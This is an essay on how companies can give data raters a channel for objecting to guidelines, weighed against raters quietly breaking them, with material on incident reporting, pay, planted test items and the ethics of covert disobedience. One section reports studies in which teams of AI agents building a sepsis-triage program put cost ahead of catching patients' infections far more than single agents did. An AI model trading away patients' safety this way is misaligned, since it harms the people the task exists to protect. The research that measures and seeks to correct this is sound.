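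The result depends heavily on the share of items that raters flag. Annotators on the Urdu exam questions raised at least one flag for every 28 judgements. At that rate, the 200 raters would send about 286 flags an hour, and the company would need at least 15 responders. However, most of the Urdu annotators' flags concerned faulty questions, which software could remove without a reply from a responder.

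Floods are harder to handle because they break the assumption that flags arrive independently. If a new guideline that everybody dislikes produces 200 extra flags in a few minutes, five responders need about ten hours to catch up, because they can clear only 20 more flags an hour than usually arrive. Grouping repeated objections is a much better remedy than hiring enough responders for the worst day. Bragg and colleagues' tool clusters workers' complaints so that a task owner can settle similar ones together. In their user study, task owners strongly preferred it to an earlier method, and experts rated the instructions written with it more highly. If half of the usual 80 flags an hour repeat an open objection and the software merges them, three responders can keep the average wait to 80 seconds.

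Raters may also coordinate their flags. If 60 raters agree in a private chat to object to the same guideline, they may have compared notes and found a real fault, or they may want to avoid tedious work. The owner of the guidelines should read objections sooner when there are more of them, but the decision should depend on the reasons given. Requests for a pause should go to the front of the queue. Otherwise, a group could stop the work by sending so many ordinary flags that the responder misses the ten-minute limit.

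### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely by themselves, offer some evidence on whether making one team member responsible for safety helps. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 tasks and found that teams of agents can behave less ethically than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (November 2026) looked for the cause and a remedy.

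In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, which is over the $100,000 limit. The share of cases the program caught therefore showed how far the agents put safety before cost.

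Each team had a manager and eight coders, who wrote separate parts of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five or less with the remaining two.

The researchers then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change anyone's code. Across the five models, the share of cases caught rose by 26 points, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. When the manager also wrote a safety document for the team, the gain was 32 points. But requiring coders to take safety concerns to the manager, the arrangement closest to an escalation channel, did not close the gap.

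One possible reason is that the manager could read the code but had no tools for editing it. Another is that the agents had little to report. In ordinary teams, an agent discovered the program's harmful results in only about 27% of runs, mostly because nobody had tested the finished program on real data.

A safety lead had less effect in another experiment, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Naming a lead raised the safety score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The lead and the safety document together raised it by 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent.

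These results apply only partly to people. The agents had no wages or careers to lose, so the experiments can't show whether frightened workers would speak to a named responder. The agents also all ran on Claude models. But Srinivasan and colleagues show that a team can miss a danger when every member does a narrow job and nobody checks the whole, even when nobody is afraid to speak. Human raters who see one item at a time could easily miss a danger in the same way. The company should therefore let its responder suspend a guideline, and give that person time to look for problems that nobody has flagged.

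### Decisions and re-labelling

When the owner of the guidelines rules on an objection, every rater should receive the decision and the reason, including those who didn't object. Hospital staff often don't get this. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 people described shortcomings in how their organisations processed incident reports. They most often complained that reports rarely changed anything (19 mentions). Others mentioned a lack of feedback (12) and blame or fear of consequences (seven). The maternity staff in *Beyond the report* disliked stock replies such as "we are recruiting", which didn't address their concerns.

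If the company keeps the dose rule, it should explain why in its reply, for instance because the model can't tell adults from small children. If it changes the rule, the reply should include the new wording and the date it takes effect.

The company then has to find the labels that the old rule produced. *Writing great instructions*, a guide by the vendor Mercor, recommends numbering each version of the guidelines and recording which version applied to each task. Otherwise a company may train its model on outdated labels, or penalize raters for answers that were correct at the time. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for a project on Chinese court decisions, also requires that annotators' work be traceable to a version and that major changes have a date and a defined scope.

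The longer a decision takes, the more work has to be re-labelled. If 2% of the 8,000 judgements an hour fall under the disputed guideline, raters produce 1,280 of them in an eight-hour day. Changing the guideline after two days means redoing 2,560 judgements, which takes 64 hours. After ten days, it means redoing 12,800, which takes 320 hours. If the owner expects to change the guideline but needs more time to write the new one, a pause may save work.

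### Pay and quality scores

If one in ten of a rater's items is disputed and she spends 45 seconds on each objection, she loses three minutes an hour. If the company pays by the item, her pay falls by about 5%. Paying by the hour avoids this if her speed target also allows for the time. A company that pays by the item could pay a fixed amount for each flag and let her join an existing objection with one click.

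Quality scores should use only her answer under the guidelines. They should leave out items with an unanswered question, because nobody has decided the correct answer yet.

Paying people for flags may encourage pointless ones. Manam and Quinn paid 40 cents a task, with a bonus of 10 cents for a correct guess about the instructions, 5 cents for a wrong one and nothing for an irrelevant one. Unlike ordinary raters, their workers therefore had a financial reason to speak up, and those who could edit the instructions often just paraphrased them. It is probably safer to pay raters for the time flagging takes, without a bonus. Raters can't use flags to avoid work, because they still have to answer the item.

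### Contract staff and client secrecy

Contract raters may have nobody to report problems to. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) compared two groups who wrote test conversations for IBM over about a year. Seven in-house annotators earned an hourly wage and could message or call the researchers. Forty annotators at an outside firm earned money for each accepted conversation and could send questions only through the firm's representative, who met the researchers weekly.

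The researchers never received feedback from the outside group on the quality of the training materials. Yet many of the faults in that group's early conversations came from difficulties that in-house annotators had already reported. In a later review, the in-house annotators accepted 87% of their own group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's.

The groups also differed in pay and experience, so the comparison can't show how much of this was due to the missing contact. But the researchers found a practical remedy, which was to use the in-house group's comments to improve the instructions for everybody. A company can do this even if its contract keeps it from speaking to the vendor's raters, as long as some of its own staff do the same work. Those staff may still miss problems that only the contract raters have, such as a time limit set by the vendor.

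A client may also want to hide its identity, its product or the reason for a rule. It can still let the vendor's responder see the reason under a confidentiality agreement and give raters a general version, such as "the model can't tell how old the user is". The vendor can't change the client's rules, so the contract should set a deadline for the client to answer objections. When passing on an objection, the vendor can leave out the rater's name and keep the guideline number and explanation.

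### Measuring whether the channel works

The number of flags is a poor measure of whether the channel works. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of research on the English National Health Service, describes a survey of staff that included people who had filed incident reports. Only 28% of them had heard what was done in response, 33% thought the main problem had been resolved, and 60% had seen similar incidents again.

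These measures tell the company more, though each can mislead when used alone:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer, including the slowest 10% | Whether responders keep up | They may send quick stock replies |
| Share of flags that change a guideline | Whether objecting has any effect | It may fall because the worst rules have gone |
| Flags per 1,000 judgements from new and contract staff | Whether people with the least security use the channel | They may get different items |
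| Unexplained departures on planted items | How often raters break a disputed rule without objecting | Some have misread the rule |

To compare contract and in-house staff fairly, the company should give both groups a random sample of the same items. If in-house raters flag 12 judgements in every 1,000 and contract raters flag 3, the contract raters may be afraid to object, or may think nobody will listen.

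The planted items help explain a change in the number of flags. Suppose flags fall from 80 to 40 an hour. If unexplained departures also fall, from 8% to 3%, the guidelines have probably improved. If departures instead rise to 15%, raters may well have given up on the channel and gone back to deciding for themselves.

### Planted items and their ethics

Bragg and colleagues describe the usual practice in crowdsourcing of planting questions with known answers, which make up 10–30% of the work, to catch people who aren't trying. To detect silent deviation, the company would plant items where the guideline's answer is clear but a reasonable person might reject the guideline. If a worker breaks the guideline without objecting to it, that answer is an unexplained departure.

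The company also needs comparison items that are just as difficult but fall under rules nobody disputes. Suppose each of the 200 raters judges ten items of each kind. If they break the disputed rules without objecting in 12% of cases and the undisputed rules in 5%, the seven-point difference is a rough estimate of silent deviation, or about 140 of the 2,000 judgements under disputed rules. Some of the difference could still come from misreading, since people may more easily misread a rule that seems odd.

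A test like this can amount to a trap, because the company knows that a rule is contentious, gives people an opportunity to break it, and watches what they do. If raters could lose their jobs over the results, they would have good reason to distrust the company and stop using the channel. The company should therefore leave out raters' names and record only whether each rater is new or experienced, and in-house or on contract. In small groups even those details could identify someone, so the company might also garble the records, as researchers did in the survey of Bangladeshi garment workers.

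The company should tell raters before they start that it runs such tests, what it measures, and that it won't discipline anyone for the results. Telling them may make the test less accurate, because people who expect planted items may follow the rules more carefully and make silent deviation look rarer than it is. Secret tests might give a more accurate figure, but raters who discovered them would have less reason to believe the company's other promises. The company could use real items from the ordinary work instead of fake ones, and it should leave out disturbing material that raters wouldn't otherwise see.

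The company also shouldn't keep a guideline just to test people on it. If it already suspects a guideline is wrong, it should review the guideline before testing anyone on it. The fairest guidelines to test are those the owner has reviewed, decided to keep and explained to every rater. A rater who then departs from one may have misread it, not seen the explanation or not accepted it. The company can ask raters as a group which of these is most common.

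## Whether channels should replace silent deviation

A good channel lets raters object without spoiling the data. It is harder to say whether it should put an end to silent deviation, because some people who quietly broke their instructions were right to do so. The case for replacement rests on five premises:

1. People who deviate silently know something that the task owner doesn't.
2. They can express it through a channel.
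3. Somebody with authority will act on it.
4. Workers who have a channel will use it instead of deviating.
5. The task owner and everyone affected gain more from this than they lose when silent deviation stops.

If some of these are false, a channel may still be worth having, but it would supplement silent deviation rather than replace it.

### Whether there is anything to report

The laboratory technician has a reason for testing samples older than 48 hours that her manager hasn't heard, but that isn't true of everybody who departs from an instruction. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. His overrides contain no useful information about the applicants. The university needs to know why he makes them, but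 he is unlikely to explain that in a comment box, so only an audit of his decisions would catch him.

Honest mistakes are a better test, because people who make them will usually explain themselves. If the technician objects, her manager can tell her that one substance in the blood breaks down after two days, if that is the case. If she enters false ages instead, nobody can correct her. Unlike silent deviation, a channel is therefore useful even when the worker is wrong.

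Some knowledge is hard to put in writing. A child-welfare screener may depart from a risk score because of something in a caller's voice that she can't describe. Sterz and colleagues suspect that people who must file a report after an override may let a bad output stand if they can't think of a good explanation. A form can reduce this problem by accepting "I can't say why, but this looks wrong", although the task owner then learns only where to look and not what is wrong.

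Other objections contain no new information. A diplomat who thinks a visa ban is cruel may know nothing about it that the minister doesn't. They disagree about what matters, and the minister can understand the objection and still keep the ban.

### Channels that absorb protest

A worker's objection often reaches a person who can't do anything about it. According to UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, managers frequently avoid asking for ideas because they lack the authority to act on them and asking would raise expectations. A vendor's team lead is in this position when the client writes the guidelines. Sterz and colleagues use the term *pseudo-option* for a choice that only seems to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button. A comment box that nobody with authority reads is also a pseudo-option.

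In 2014, Disneyland's puppeteers began to organise for better pay, safer equipment and more say in the design of their puppets, which were injuring their backs and shoulders. After nearly two years of negotiation they won a contract, ratified in 2017, with a base wage of $12.25 an hour, paid time off and a room to rest in. HEC Paris reports that Disney then cut their hours, reassigned staff and eventually closed the show. Holm, Fong and Anteby (2024) studied the case in *The perils of voice veneer*. "Voice veneer" is voice that exists only on the surface, and HEC Paris warns that it can erode trust, wear people down and make them less likely to speak up again. This is one workplace, and a theme park may close a show for many reasons, but the contract was of little use to the puppeteers once their work was gone.

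Management researchers use the term *pseudo voice* for asking employees for their views with no intention of considering them. In a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare company, those with more opportunity to give their views generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker among employees who thought their manager ignored what they said. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams. The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show whether the conflict or the speaking up less came first.

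Token consultation may do more damage when workers believe it is sincere. Being consulted tends to make people feel fairly treated and more willing to accept a decision, and this can happen even if the manager never meant to listen, as long as nobody notices. Raters who had been quietly breaking a bad guideline might then start following it and produce worse data, while feeling better about their work.

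Publishing the outcome of every objection wouldn't make a company listen, but raters could at least see that it wasn't listening.

### Whether workers would switch

Nobody seems to have measured whether a new channel reduces silent deviation. Stumpf (2023) notes that employees tend to keep speaking up if managers responded well to earlier suggestions. But employees who speak up more may still hide as many deviations as before, and several of the officials O'Leary studied turned to covert resistance after open dissent failed.

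A rater whose objection fails can comply, leave or deviate. If she deviates, she is in more danger than if she had never objected, because the company knows she disliked the rule. So a rater who expects to lose the argument and plans to break the rule anyway has a good reason not to object. The company would then hear mostly from people who were going to obey, and might wrongly conclude that everyone else was content.

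Removing names from objections helps with this, but it helps less when the task owner is at fault. Suppose a company tells raters to give high marks to answers that conceal a dangerous defect in its product. The company already knows about the defect, so all it learns from an anonymous objection is that someone disapproves, while a named one also lets it identify which rater to drop.

Such a rater would do better to go to an outside authority, if the law covers her complaint, or to refuse and leave. Silent deviation may achieve very little, because majority voting removes most of the effect of a small minority. But when an operator decides cases alone, each of her deviations takes effect.

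### What silent deviation is worth

Whether a channel works better than silent deviation depends on how often the objectors are right and how often the task owner listens. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disputed rule covers 1,000 cases a month and workers silently break it in 300 of them. Breaking a bad rule prevents one unit of harm per case, and breaking a good rule causes one. With a channel, everybody follows the rule until the owner answers. The owner never drops a good rule but accepts only some of the sound objections. When the owner accepts one, the correction applies to all 1,000 cases.

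The table shows the average harm prevented each month after the owner has answered.

| Chance that the objectors are right | Silent deviation | Channel, owner accepts 80% of sound objections | Channel, owner accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 800 | 200 |
| 70% | 120 | 560 | 140 |
| 50% | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| 30% | −120 | 240 | 60 |

In the 70% row, silent deviation prevents 300 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 120 units, and the responsive owner prevents 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 560. Even the owner who rejects four in five sound objections prevents more than silent deviation does, unless the objectors are right more than 75% of the time. The channel has this advantage because a changed rule applies to everyone's cases and because the channel stops the workers who are wrong.

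Wrongly breaking a rule may also do more harm than rightly breaking it prevents. If wrongly breaking the rule does ten units of harm instead of one, silent deviation at 70% accuracy causes 690 units of harm a month. The technician's rule may well be like this, since a second needle is a nuisance but a false test result can lead to the wrong treatment.

If the answer takes a month, the workers in the 70% row also give up 120 units while they comply and wait. Making that up takes about eight days with the responsive owner and six months with the unresponsive one. After six months, many raters will have moved to another project.

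These averages are a good guide only if later cases can make up for earlier ones, which they can't for a family whose visa application comes up today. The worker handling the application could openly refuse to reject it, but her manager may give the file to a colleague who will. Covert deviation can then prevent a harm that objecting or refusing would not, as the diplomat Sugihara's secret visas did. Most disputes over rating guidelines are different because a company can hold back a disputed item and relabel it later.

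### A boss who needs willing workers

Workers who might resist an order may also improve the orders they get. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) models this "passive resistance" in a firm with an owner, a decision-maker who chooses one of two projects, and an implementer who carries it out.

1. The owner sets the chance, *β*, that the implementer will prefer the same project as the decision-maker. Everybody knows *β*.
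2. The decision-maker receives private evidence about which project is right. It is correct with probability *α*, which is above one half. She orders a project and can't change her mind.
3. The implementer learns which project he prefers and how much effort would cost him. He then decides whether to work hard, and nobody can see whether he does.
4. The project succeeds only if it was the right one and he worked hard.

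Neither of them earns money from success, but both enjoy it, especially when the project was their own favourite. The decision-maker is therefore tempted to order her favourite regardless of the evidence.

In an invented example, her evidence is right 80% of the time. She values a success with project 1, her favourite, at 35, and a success with project 2 at 10. An implementer who believes she follows the evidence works hard 80% of the time on a project he likes and 40% of the time on one he doesn't. If he thinks she would have ordered project 1 anyway, he learns nothing from the order, and he works hard on it only 50% of the time even if he likes it.

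Now suppose the evidence favours project 2. If the implementer certainly shares her taste, ordering project 2 is worth 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.2 to her, and ordering project 1 is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 35 = 3.5. She ignores the evidence. If he is equally likely to prefer either project, he works hard 60% of the time on average, and she follows it:

| | He certainly shares her taste | He may prefer either project |
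|---|---|---|
| Value to her of ordering project 1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Value to her of ordering project 2 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| What she orders in general | Always project 1 | Whatever the evidence favours |
| Chance that the project succeeds | 25% | 48% |

The firm gains because the decision-maker chooses the right project more often and the implementer has more faith in her orders. But it loses some of his effort because he dislikes half of those orders. If her evidence were right only 55% of the time, following it would succeed in about 23% of cases, slightly less often than always choosing the project they both like. Landier and colleagues conclude that dissent helps the firm only when the decision-maker's evidence is good enough.

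For the effect to occur, the decision-maker has to know that the implementer might resist, but she doesn't have to see any dissent, and she doesn't know his preference when she gives the order. In the example, suppose he honestly told her his preference beforehand. If he preferred project 2, she would still follow the evidence, and the chance of success would stay at 48%. If he preferred project 1, she would go back to ordering it every time, and the chance would fall to 25%. The average is 36.5%, so his openness would harm the firm. Landier and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such messages might destroy the benefit of dissent under some conditions, but they say dissenting implementers are still the best choice in many cases.

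This is a real argument against a channel that reveals in advance which orders each worker will go along with, but a much weaker one for silent deviation. The implementer in the model knows nothing useful about the projects, so he has no information to report, whereas raters often have some. He also resists by working less, not by secretly carrying out the other project and reporting it as the one he was told to do. If a company believes that all its raters comply, their hidden deviations can't influence the guidelines it writes.

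The model suggests that people who give orders shouldn't pick their own staff. When the evidence is neither very good nor very bad, the decision-maker prefers an implementer who always agrees with her, although the owner would be better off with one who might disagree. Someone who writes guidelines and removes raters for disagreeing may be making the same mistake.

In a companion study of real companies, Landier and colleagues found better performance where more of the top executives were in their posts before the chief executive arrived. They point out that this doesn't test their theory. Such executives may be more willing to warn the board, in which case the companies benefited from their speaking up.

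### Rawls and the defenders of covert disobedience

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether principled disobedience has to be open. Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. He wants it to be public because he sees it as a way of addressing other people. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he compares it to public speech and says it makes the majority consider whether to acknowledge the minority's claims. It therefore needs an audience with some sense of justice.

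He distinguishes this from *conscientious refusal*, in which a person won't comply with an order but needn't be trying to persuade anybody. The authorities may well know about the refusal. When it is hidden from them, he calls it *conscientious evasion*. A pacifist who tells the draft board that he won't serve is refusing, and one who slips away is evading. Silent deviation is closest to evasion but more deceptive, because a company that receives a false label thinks the label is true, whereas an army can see that a soldier is missing.

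According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Rawls's demand for openness includes acting in the open, giving one's name, warning the authorities in advance and taking responsibility. Dworkin and Smart object to the warning because the authorities can use it to prevent the protest. Greenawalt, Brownlee and Scheuerman allow people to act secretly and anonymously if they take responsibility afterwards. On this view, Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency were civil disobedience because, although he copied the documents in secret, he later gave his name and his reasons.

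Delmas agrees with Rawls that covert acts aren't civil, but doesn't think this settles whether they are justified. She calls them "uncivil" and judges each kind on its merits. Brownlee is more suspicious of hiding, which she thinks casts doubt on a conscientious objector's sincerity. That seems unfair to a rater who hides because she needs her wages, although hiding does make it harder for others to tell her from a lazy one.

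The threat of punishment gives a worker good reason to withhold her name, but weaker reason to leave a false record in place. Scheuerman argues that nobody can reasonably expect protesters to accept punishment if they face heavy fines or very long sentences. Greenawalt adds that punishment may stop them from helping anyone in future, and Zinn holds that the state is wrong to punish justified disobedience at all. But a worker can often correct a false record without identifying herself. The technician could send her manager an unsigned list of the samples whose ages are wrong, though in so small a laboratory he may guess who wrote it.

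She could also own up later, as Snowden did. If she kept a private list of the samples and gave it to the manager after a month, he could correct the records and look at the results. A promise of immunity could encourage this. But neither course works if disclosing the act would undo it, as with Thoreau's help to escaped slaves.

Greenawalt suggests that an official who breaks a particular duty may sometimes serve the purpose of the office better than one who follows it scrupulously. Jurors do something like this when they acquit a person who broke a law they consider unjust. Their verdict is public, but it looks the same as an acquittal for lack of evidence, so lawmakers can't tell from one verdict that the jury rejected the law. Many judges also forbid any mention of the practice in court, so jurors can't discuss it openly.

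All of these arguments concern citizens and states. A rater can leave a project far more easily than a citizen can leave a country, so she has less excuse for staying and deceiving the company. But she also has less of a duty to follow the company's guidelines than a citizen has to obey a democratic law, since she had no vote on them.

### The task or one's own judgement

AI safety researchers disagree about what they want from the humans inside a system. In a thought experiment called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a person answers a question by putting parts of it to other people, who can do the same, without limit. Researchers use it to think about an idealised version of a proposed training method.

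One reason to trust the final answer is that everyone involved means well and reasons as people normally do. The system then depends on each person's judgement. The rival view is that a well-meaning worker might still accidentally hand control to an unsafe process, so a safety team should write a manual for breaking questions down, test it on many people, and have the workers apply it. On this view, the workers are there mainly because a complete list of questions and rules would be too long to write.

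A critic of the manual replies that researchers must still notice every important problem in advance, which the method was meant to avoid. The manual's defenders partly agree, but say people following it can still catch things it missed. For example, they can spot a typing error in a question and answer the question that was meant.

Neither side discusses workers who deviate in secret, but secrecy would cause problems for both. If the system relies on the manual, secret departures from it make the team's tests a poor guide to what workers will do. If it relies on judgement, the people who use an answer still need to know how it was reached. Small misunderstandings could also build up as questions pass from person to person, and nobody could trace one that a worker had disguised as compliance.

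Writers on human oversight give operators more freedom. Gaube and colleagues want overseers to step in when their professional judgement calls for it, not only when a rule or law does. Sterz and colleagues say overseers should intend to reduce risk while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others, which is a duty to the people affected as well as to the employer. But other people can see all the interventions that Gaube and colleagues list, such as correcting an output, flagging a case or escalating a decision.

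Raters fall in between. They need to use their judgement when the guidelines don't cover a case, but they can follow clear guidelines and still object to them.

### Where each case is stronger

Replacing silent deviation with a channel makes most sense when a decision can wait or be reversed, many people apply the same rule, and a worker who is wrong could do real damage. It also requires a task owner who has changed rules in response to past objections. Most rating work meets the first three conditions, but whether it meets the last depends on the company.

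The case for silent deviation is stronger when the harm is grave and will happen before anyone answers a report, and when a worker who refused openly would only be replaced. It is stronger still if the task owner intends the harm or punishes people who object. The worker should also have good reason to think she is right, since nobody will be able to correct her. An operator who decides cases alone may occasionally meet these conditions, but one of three raters labeling the same item rarely will.

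Task owners and workers can reach different answers. A company has good reason to build a channel even if some raters keep deviating, because it learns something from every objection. But raters have good reason to stop deviating only if the channel works, and they can't know that when it opens. The company therefore has to act first, by answering objections and changing some rules before it can be sure everyone is following them.
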